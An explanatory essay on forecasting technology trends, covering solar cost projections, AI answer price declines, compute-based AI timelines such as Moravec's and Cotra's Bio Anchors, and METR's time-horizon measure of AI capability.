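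Both the expert and the model forecasts were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policy and market changes across the whole energy sector. The comparison provides few independent tests, because those changes affected related technologies together and the forecasts covered at most ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers don't take the result as proof that models beat experts in general.

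Expert forecasts of cost have been too low as well as too high. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Nuclear costs were rising and solar costs were falling, so in both cases the experts seem to have expected less change than occurred. One explanation, climate policy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, is that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power has already had one.

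Experts may do better when asked about features of a technology they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customized. Researchers then look up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. When the method was tested against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. It is most useful for new technologies, which have no trend to extend yet.

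### Solar power and the level line

A well-known failure to extend a trend comes from the solar power scenarios that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. Edition after edition showed yearly additions leveling off near their latest value, but installations kept growing at about the same percentage rate as before.

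Holding annual additions at last year's level assumes that percentage growth will slow. If a total has been growing by 44% a year and now stands at 100, with 31 added in the past year, adding another 31 next year would reduce growth to 31%.

| Years ahead | Total if additions stay flat | Growth in that year | Total if growth stays at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 31% | 144 |
| 5 | 253 | 14% | 619 |
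| 10 | 406 | 8% | 3,834 |

A flat line in additions therefore implies that growth drops by almost a third at once and keeps dropping.

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. They show what would happen under stated policies, and governments kept adopting stronger ones. This defense is logically sound, and Way and colleagues likewise describe the agency's model as choosing the cheapest available technology over time, subject to policy choices. But scenarios that assume too little policy every year are a poor guide to the future, and anyone who planned a power grid around them was using them as forecasts.

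The defense also works less well for costs. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made with the large models that climate researchers use, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. By 2020, the cost was about 20% of its 2010 level, compared with 77% in the average projection and more than half in the most optimistic. The projections covered a wide range of climate policies, so it is hard to blame the miss on the policies alone.

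One cause of these errors was the *floor cost*, a level below which modelers assumed the price would never fall. Actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues found no good evidence for using them. Gambhir is less sure and thinks shortages of key materials could still create floors. Errors in cost and deployment can also reinforce each other. If a model that picks the cheapest technology overestimates the cost of solar panels, it installs few of them, and under Wright's law their projected cost then stays high. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

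Growth of 44% a year must eventually end, since solar power can't supply more energy than the world uses. Forecasters usually model this with an S-curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the market is full. The ceiling is hard to locate early on. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, growth that began at 44% a year has slowed only to about 41%. If the ceiling is twice as high, growth has slowed to about 43%, and one bad year for the industry would hide the difference. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

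Way and colleagues assume a growth path instead of estimating a ceiling from the curve. In their fast scenario, solar power, wind and batteries keep their current growth for another decade and replace fossil fuels within two decades. Once they dominate, their growth slows to 2% a year, the same as total energy demand. Under Wright's law with a learning rate of 20%, that growth eventually lowers costs by only about 0.6% a year, while under Moore's law costs would keep falling by 10% a year indefinitely. I would trust Wright's law more for this stage, though the backtests contain almost no technologies that had reached it.

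### A record that stopped

The world airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, after decades in which it seemed likely to keep rising. Astral Codex Ten describes the rise as a series of three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Each type improved until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising because no government or company has wanted to pay for the next generation.

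Progress in computer chips had a similar structure but lasted longer. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as many S-curves laid end to end, one for each innovation. It also mentions Rock's law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Over twenty years, transistor density grew about a thousandfold and the cost of a factory about 32-fold. Chip companies kept paying for new factories because each generation of chips opened a bigger market, whereas faster aircraft had no such market.

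An engineer who knew what ramjets could do, or an economist who knew what governments would pay for, might have foreseen that the airspeed record would stop rising. For a forecaster who has only the graph, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has run for *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is *s*/(*T* + *s*). After thirty years of solar growth, the law gives a 25% chance of a break within ten years. For the airspeed record in 1976, after 73 years of powered flight, it gives only about a 1% chance of a break within a year.

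The record also differs from the cost series in the backtests because it is the best performance achieved at any price. It depends on whether some buyer will pay for extreme performance, while the cost of a watt depends on millions of ordinary buyers.

### The price of an AI's answer

Researchers track AI performance with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. They can use the results to build either a performance series, which tracks the best model's score over time, or a cost series, which tracks the lowest cost at which any model reaches a given score.

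Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games for Epoch AI. This cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests that this pace goes back to late 2021. They found no decline as fast in the history of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing.

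Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents. They calculate this as a 725-fold fall, which is about 81-fold a year (725^(1/1.5)). At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold, to about 0.6 cents.

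Part of the gap depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first, the cost of reaching that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. The 13-fold figure averages over new and old scores, while the GPQA example starts on the day a score was first reached.

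Age explains only the smaller part of the gap, though. If the pace slows smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price should fall about 90- to 140-fold in the first 18 months. GPQA's price fell by at least five times that factor. These prices also fall in steps, when a cheaper model comes out, so a rate measured between two model launches can be well above the typical one. Such an example shows how far a price can fall, but its rate is a poor basis for extrapolation.

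Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar method on prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year. Their estimate for GPQA Diamond was 5.3-fold, with a 90% range from 2.4 to 11.5. For a benchmark of real programming tasks, the range was wide enough to include no decline. Like Epoch AI, they found that high scores got cheaper much faster than low ones, 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

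| What the series follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of a given score, average (Roodman and Bye) | Falls 13-fold |
| The same, when the score is new | Falls 75-fold |
| The same, two years later | Falls 4.7-fold |
| Cost of 75% on GPQA Diamond, January 2025 to mid-2026 | Falls about 81-fold |
| Cost of a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Cost of running the best model of the day (Gundlach and colleagues) | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

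Earlier estimates were much higher, with Epoch AI putting the price declines at 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the unit, because the earlier work tracked the price per token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes). Newer models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens per question, so the price of a token can fall faster than the price of an answer.

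A price can also fall because a seller accepts losses. Nils Lehr noted in a comment on Epoch AI's post that investors are paying for AI companies to run at a loss. *Open-weight* models provide a partial check. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company can host them, which leaves little room for markups. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell about 4.6-fold a year for these models. They credit about 3-fold a year to better software and model design, after allowing for cheaper chips. So the trend includes real technical progress, but at less than the headline rate.

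### Why the price trend doesn't date a new ability

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a level that no model has reached. Call *C* what it would cost today to answer one question at that level, and *B* the most that anyone would pay. If the price of that level is already falling 13-fold a year, it arrives after

log(*C*/*B*) / log 13 years.

The wait is 1.8 years if *C* is a hundred times *B*, 3.6 years if it is ten thousand times *B*, and 7.2 years if it is a hundred million times *B*. If today's methods can't reach the level at any price, *C* doesn't exist and the formula gives no date. The price record supplies the 13-fold yearly fall but not *C*, because the price series for a score begins only when some model has reached it. Prices can keep falling for scores already reached without bringing a higher score any closer.

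Falling computing prices raise scores a little, because a company can use more computing on each question. The size of the effect depends on the skill. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the test stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, a little over half of the yearly gain remained at fixed cost. A line of models that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year on the overall trend and 66% on the fixed-cost trend. About 85% of the gain remained on competition mathematics and about 80% on programming tasks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that training on those tasks had improved the models without making them more expensive to run.

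This is also how the best model can become more expensive while the cost of reaching any given score falls. In an illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but scoring one point higher takes a hundred times as much computing per answer, the cost of the best available answer rises tenfold.

The rate at which the best models improve can change without any sign of it in prices. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The 13-fold price trend covers both kinds of model, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have predicted from it that a kind with faster-rising scores was coming.

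Forecasters can use a price trend to estimate when something AI already does will become cheap enough to use widely. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in about 1.8 years. If models have been able to do the task for a couple of years, 4.7-fold is the better rate, and the drop would take about three years.

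## Forecasting AI from computing power

Forecasters can't use falling prices to predict when AI will gain a new ability, because nobody knows how much computation that ability takes. Some forecasters guess how much would be enough for human-level AI, usually by studying the brain. They then project how much computation AI developers will be able to use in each coming year and find the year when the projection reaches that amount.

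If developers can use an amount *C* today, and it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the required amount *R* after

log(*R*/*C*) / log *g* years.

Suppose the required compute, *R*, is a million times current compute, *C*. If compute doubles every year, the wait is about 20 years. If the requirement is ten times larger, the wait grows only to about 23 years. If compute instead quadruples every year, the wait for the original requirement falls to about 10 years. An error in the estimated requirement therefore changes the forecast less than an error in the growth rate, as long as growth is fast.

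### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec started with the retina, because researchers understood it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system. Computer vision programs needed about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) equates this to the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. Moravec scaled up the retina's figure by the number of neurons to estimate 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, then plotted the historical fall in the cost of computing and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030.

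The hardware became available a little earlier than predicted. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card released in 2017, could do about 11 trillion, but no one achieved human-level AI with any of these machines.

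Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain kept rising. It was 1 trillion operations a second in the early 1970s, 10 trillion in 1988 and 100 trillion in the 1998 book *Robot*, which scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count. But the forecast date hardly moved, because the cost of computing had started to fall faster in the 1990s. *Robot* predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach that level by about 2030.

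A larger problem is that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain. AI developers also need computation for training, in which a program adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. A rough way to include learning is to count the operations a brain does in its first thirty years, which is about a billion seconds. At 100 trillion operations a second, the total is about 10²³. OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3, which was far from human-level.

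Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued in the 1970s that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The idle supercomputers of the 2000s seem to support McCarthy. But Moravec also had evidence from robotics. Researchers there had worked with about a million operations a second for decades, and when they got a hundred times as much in the 1990s, robots began to do things that had been out of reach, such as driving long distances at speed. More computing power had made progress possible, but researchers still didn't know how much was enough.

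### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released a much more detailed forecast, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra asked when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The report projected three quantities and compared the result with several guesses about how much computing power the training would require.

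Cotra first assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, until it reached 1% of GDP. For the United States, that would happen around 2042. After that, spending would grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

Cotra also forecast the price of computation, assuming that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10²⁶. Cotra assumed the price would then halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. Choosing this rate posed the same problem that demographers faced when deciding which years of Japanese data to fit. The price had fallen slowly from 2008 to 2018 and faster over the longer record. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative, but was unwilling to extend ten slow years over a period several times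 as long, and chose a rate in between. Cotra calls these price forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", in quotations from the report collected by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Cotra converted this algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of computation. The result is *effective compute*, which Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 10²⁷. Cotra's assumptions amount to efficiency gains of about 30% a year.

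The last step is the requirement. Cotra considered four biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020:

- the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood
- the computation needed to train an artificial network as powerful as the brain
- the same, but with the number of settings to learn taken from the amount of information in the human genome
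- all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms

The second of these depends on how long a task the AI must learn to plan. If it can learn from one-second tasks, each practice attempt uses a second of brain-scale computation, but if it needs year-long tasks, each attempt uses 30 million times as much. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks, which brought the number of hypotheses to six.

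Ajeya Cotra spread probability over these six and calculated, for each future year, how much of it fell below the effective compute someone could afford by then. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports. Cotra warned when posting the draft that the numbers were "very much in flux". In August 2022, Cotra moved the date for a 50% chance from 2050 to 2040.

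### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model, which has much in common with Cotra's, with growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) applies the comparison to Cotra's model. By Epoch AI's figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and prices, didn't account for developers' longer training runs, and was badly wrong only on algorithms, forecasting that their efficiency would grow 30% a year when it actually grew 200%.

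Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This seems to be a slip, because 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute. Cotra's own growth factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 multiply to about 2.4. GPT-3 took something like 10²³ operations, and the middle of Cotra's range was about a trillion times higher. Compute would take 21.6 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but 32 years at 2.4-fold.

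The table shows how long the crossing takes when Epoch AI's growth rates replace one or both of Cotra's. It is only an illustration, because Cotra's model also capped spending, limited how far algorithms could improve, and spread the requirement over a very wide range.

| Growth rates used | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
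|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.8× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 32 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 1.8× | 3.0× | 5.5× | 16 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the first row ends in 2052, also the year of Cotra's 50% estimate, and the last row ends around the start of 2032. In logarithms, algorithmic progress accounts for about 55% of the shortfall and physical compute for the other 45%, so the hardware forecast was less accurate than Alexander suggests. An error that turns 3.6-fold growth into 1.8-fold looks tolerable for one year, but over ten years it compounds to a thousandfold difference.

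Alexander also reports that when Crox puts Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date on which AI could automate the whole economy becomes 2030. The growth rates alone moved that date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², after judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, that cut brings the date forward by another three and a half years.

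The new date has not been confirmed either. Alexander judges it better because it matches what informed people now expect, but those people have seen the same growth in compute. The central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They note that the field has almost no forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and ask for independent tests of these models like those that climate models undergo.

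### How ImageNet misled the forecast

Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The estimate rested mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used to test image recognition. They measured how much computation later systems needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

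Cotra then lowered this rate for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as ImageNet, but nobody can optimize the training of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons are sensible, though Cotra noted that some readers would prefer to raise the rate.

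The adjustment explains about a third of the error in algorithmic progress (again in logarithms). The other two thirds come from the benchmark, because even the unadjusted rate of 1.7-fold was far below 3-fold. AlexNet's accuracy was a fixed target from 2012, and by 2019 researchers had found most of the easy ways to reach it with less computing power. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets, and Astral Codex Ten identifies this as the source of Cotra's error. Prices for AI answers likewise fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. Forecasting AI that doesn't exist yet requires the rate of progress on new, hard targets, but the ImageNet rate measured progress on an old one.

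A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute used the same benchmark. It included 80 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. The question about algorithmic progress asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet, so having more forecasters could not correct an error caused by that choice of benchmark. Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on algorithmic progress, spending and hardware prices into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Although their forecasts were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date, some had already turned out to be inaccurate by 2023.

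The episode also shows that effective compute, which looks like an input, is only partly one. A forecaster can measure physical compute by counting chips and hours, but has to measure efficiency by how little compute developers need to reach a chosen result, such as a given accuracy on ImageNet. Choosing a different result gives a different growth rate for effective compute. Efficiency gains in one generation of models also may not carry over fully to the next, and algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on compute.

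### Objections from Yudkowsky and Nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach. He thought the anchors had no real connection to the amount of computation that AI would need, and that averaging several guesses doesn't help when they all come from the same lack of understanding of how to build a mind. He also expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers in 1920 could build an airplane that no budget would have let them build in 1900.

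Alexander replies that the anchors hardly mattered. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. This supports the forecast's stability but doesn't answer Yudkowsky, since a guess can be stable and wrong. The fast growth of computation is a better answer. A thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by eight years if computation grows 2.4-fold a year, but by only three if it grows 10.7-fold. The requirement therefore matters less than it did in 2020, provided that some amount of computation is enough with roughly today's methods.

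There is still little evidence about how much computing power is required. The shortest-task version looks too low, because AI systems can now do many tasks that take people hours but remain below human level overall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees when tested on its own staff's work. The highest anchors remain untested.

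People also disagree about whether a new method has arrived. The main candidate is reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. Alexander considers them too small a change to count as the shift that Yudkowsky predicted. Others reply that they changed the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. By one estimate, GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A defender of Cotra can answer that the gains from longer reasoning soon become expensive, since developers pay for the extra computation again with each question. Progress has accelerated, but so far compute has kept growing too.

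Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's dates were too late. Many people were looking for faster methods, he said, so AI would arrive early if deep learning worked quickly or if someone found something better. He was right about the dates, and deep learning has worked quickly.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's calculation mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander considers this unfair, since the date still depends on how fast computing gets cheaper and how much is required. But the objection is sound for the later decades of the forecast. Once spending reaches its cap around 2042, nearly all further growth comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and Cotra allowed the price of computation to keep halving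 until the late 2070s, when a dollar would buy 2.5 million times as much computation as in 2025. For dates before 2040, the forecast depends more on growth in spending and less on Moore's law.

Nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress deserved little trust because it came from one paper about image classifiers. That remark has held up better than the main objection. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, identified a related flaw. Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values for the growth rates, though it used a wide range for the requirement. The table of crossing times suggests how large the effect was. If physical compute could grow 1.8- to 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency 1.3- to 3-fold, the same requirement would be met between 2032 and 2052. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early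 as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### What happens if compute slows down

All of these forecasts assume that compute keeps growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of a slowdown. It forecasts AI's *time horizon* rather than a date for human-level AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a given probability. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

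Their model has two parts. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*).

Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, using an amount of compute *E*, and new ideas may become harder to find as efficiency rises:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. This means that β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*, or

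growth of *A* = (λ/β) · growth of *E*.

If efficiency grows more slowly than the balanced rate, the fraction rises and efficiency growth speeds up; if it grows faster, the reverse happens. With compute growing as fast as it has been, efficiency growth gets close to the balanced rate within months.

Now let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

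growth of *Y* = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute.

Time horizons and compute have both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019, so ε must have been constant too. The time horizon is then a power of effective compute, the only kind of relationship in which both can follow log-linear trends. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of fourfold growth a year gives twofold growth a year.

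Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, and related work on OpenAI estimates λ/β at about 0.95. The multiplier is therefore about 0.89, so ten times as much compute gives a time horizon nearly eight times as long. With this multiplier, the time horizon doubles every seven months if compute grows 3.8-fold a year, which is close to the actual growth of OpenAI's compute through 2025.

To check that ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms and varied the compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, and a single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size. But they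 inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line bends slightly at the top.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, which continues near the historical pace until about 2028 and slows after that. An AI would have a 50% chance of completing a one-month task by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years.

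Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If the growth of time horizons falls to a third of its old pace in 2028, a milestone that the old trend reaches in 2029 arrives in 2031, and one that the old trend reaches in 2031 arrives in 2037. The delays are longer still if the bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version of the model that includes the bend, one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

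The forecast depends most on the assumption that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. They also tested a case where researchers matter too, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this test covers only human staff. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research labor could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year, and slower growth in compute could have a much smaller effect on algorithmic progress.

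We can't yet tell from past data whether AI progress follows compute or calendar time. Compute, staff and time horizons all grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so a trend in calendar time fits as well as one in compute. Backtests can't separate Moore's law from Wright's law for the same reason. The Llama and Qwen comparison supports the link between training compute and time horizon when algorithms are fixed, but it doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if experiments became scarce.

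The model provides a separate check on Cotra's weakest number, her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Working backwards from time horizons, it implies that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 37. Even the low end of that wide range is above her figure of 1.3.

Growth in the leading companies' compute has not slowed so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and that Anthropic's was quadrupling, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, as Cotra assumed, OpenAI's compute is growing 3.9-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that corresponds to a seven-month doubling. The world's total AI compute grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, and the leading companies' compute can't grow faster than the total for long. The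 next table uses the 0.89 multiplier to show the effect of slower growth.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.8× (matches the 2019–2025 trend) | 7 months |
| 2.6× (the world's AI compute in the past year) | 10 months |
| 2× | 14 months |
| 1.5× | 23 months |

Research compute could slow sooner than total compute, because companies also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand for them is growing about 10-fold. If companies meet more of that demand at the expense of experiments, their total spending will overstate research compute, the input that matters in this model. Capital spending on AI rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 52%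 a year. With chips becoming 1.3 times as cost-effective annually, the amount of compute added would roughly double each year. If spending grows no faster, the world's stock of compute will in time grow at about the same rate. Time horizons would then double about every 14 months, unless AI research comes to depend less on compute than the model assumes.

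## Forecasting AI from measured capability

A forecast based on compute depends on a guess about how much computation an ability requires. Forecasters can avoid the guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extrapolating the trend. They mostly use three outcome variables: the percentage of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon.

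None of these measures of AI capability has units as solid as years of life or dollars per watt. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that represents the same amount everywhere on its scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. A small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has hit a wall, therefore depend partly on the scale. Forecasters can still use an uneven scale to estimate when a model will reach a particular score.

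### Why percentage scores mislead at both ends

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player has to figure out unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

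A forecaster in March could hardly have predicted that rise by extending a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the best score was 0.3% half a year earlier and 0.9% in March.

| What the forecaster extends | Time to reach 70% |
|---|---|
| Score, in a straight line | 58 years |
| Logarithm of the odds of success, in a straight line | 2.5 years |
| Score, by a constant percentage | 2 years |
| What happened | 8 months |

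A score near zero reflects only a few successes, so the slope of a trend fitted to such scores is mostly noise, and a model can improve a great deal before its score moves at all. Erdil (2025) made the same point about tests of robotics and remote work in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. Current systems would do very badly on these tests, and extrapolating their scores in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away.

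A straight line from under 1% in March to 70.3% in November passes 100% by the following spring, which is impossible. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the odds avoids that problem, but it never reaches 100%. Progress measured in percentage points also looks slow near 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four points, but it cuts the failure rate from 5% to 1%. Once a model scores 100%, later models cannot score higher.

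Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores under two setups differ by 30 points in the same month, so a forecaster who mixes setups could mistake a change in test conditions for progress.

An index such as Epoch AI's can keep rising after models reach the top score on one benchmark, because it links easy benchmarks with hard ones. It uses *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that such an index is hard to interpret because its points have no meaning outside it.

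### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that has no ceiling and uses a familiar unit, human time.

METR writes self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the result. The first study used 170 tasks, and the later version of the suite has 228. Skilled people attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement of human time and uses an expert's estimate. An AI then attempts each task six times on its own.

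METR next fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*.

A more capable AI has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

Suppose *β* is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is two hours. The AI then has a 67% chance on one-hour tasks and a 33% chance on four-hour tasks. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.7 is about 2, so the 80% horizon is two halvings below the 50% horizon, at 30 minutes. If *β* is the same for every AI, the two horizons always differ by this factor of four and take the same time to double.

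Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points from 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line (*r*² = 0.98), with the horizon doubling about every seven months. The researchers extended the line and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. The method doesn't build in the exponential trend, because it estimates each horizon without using release dates.

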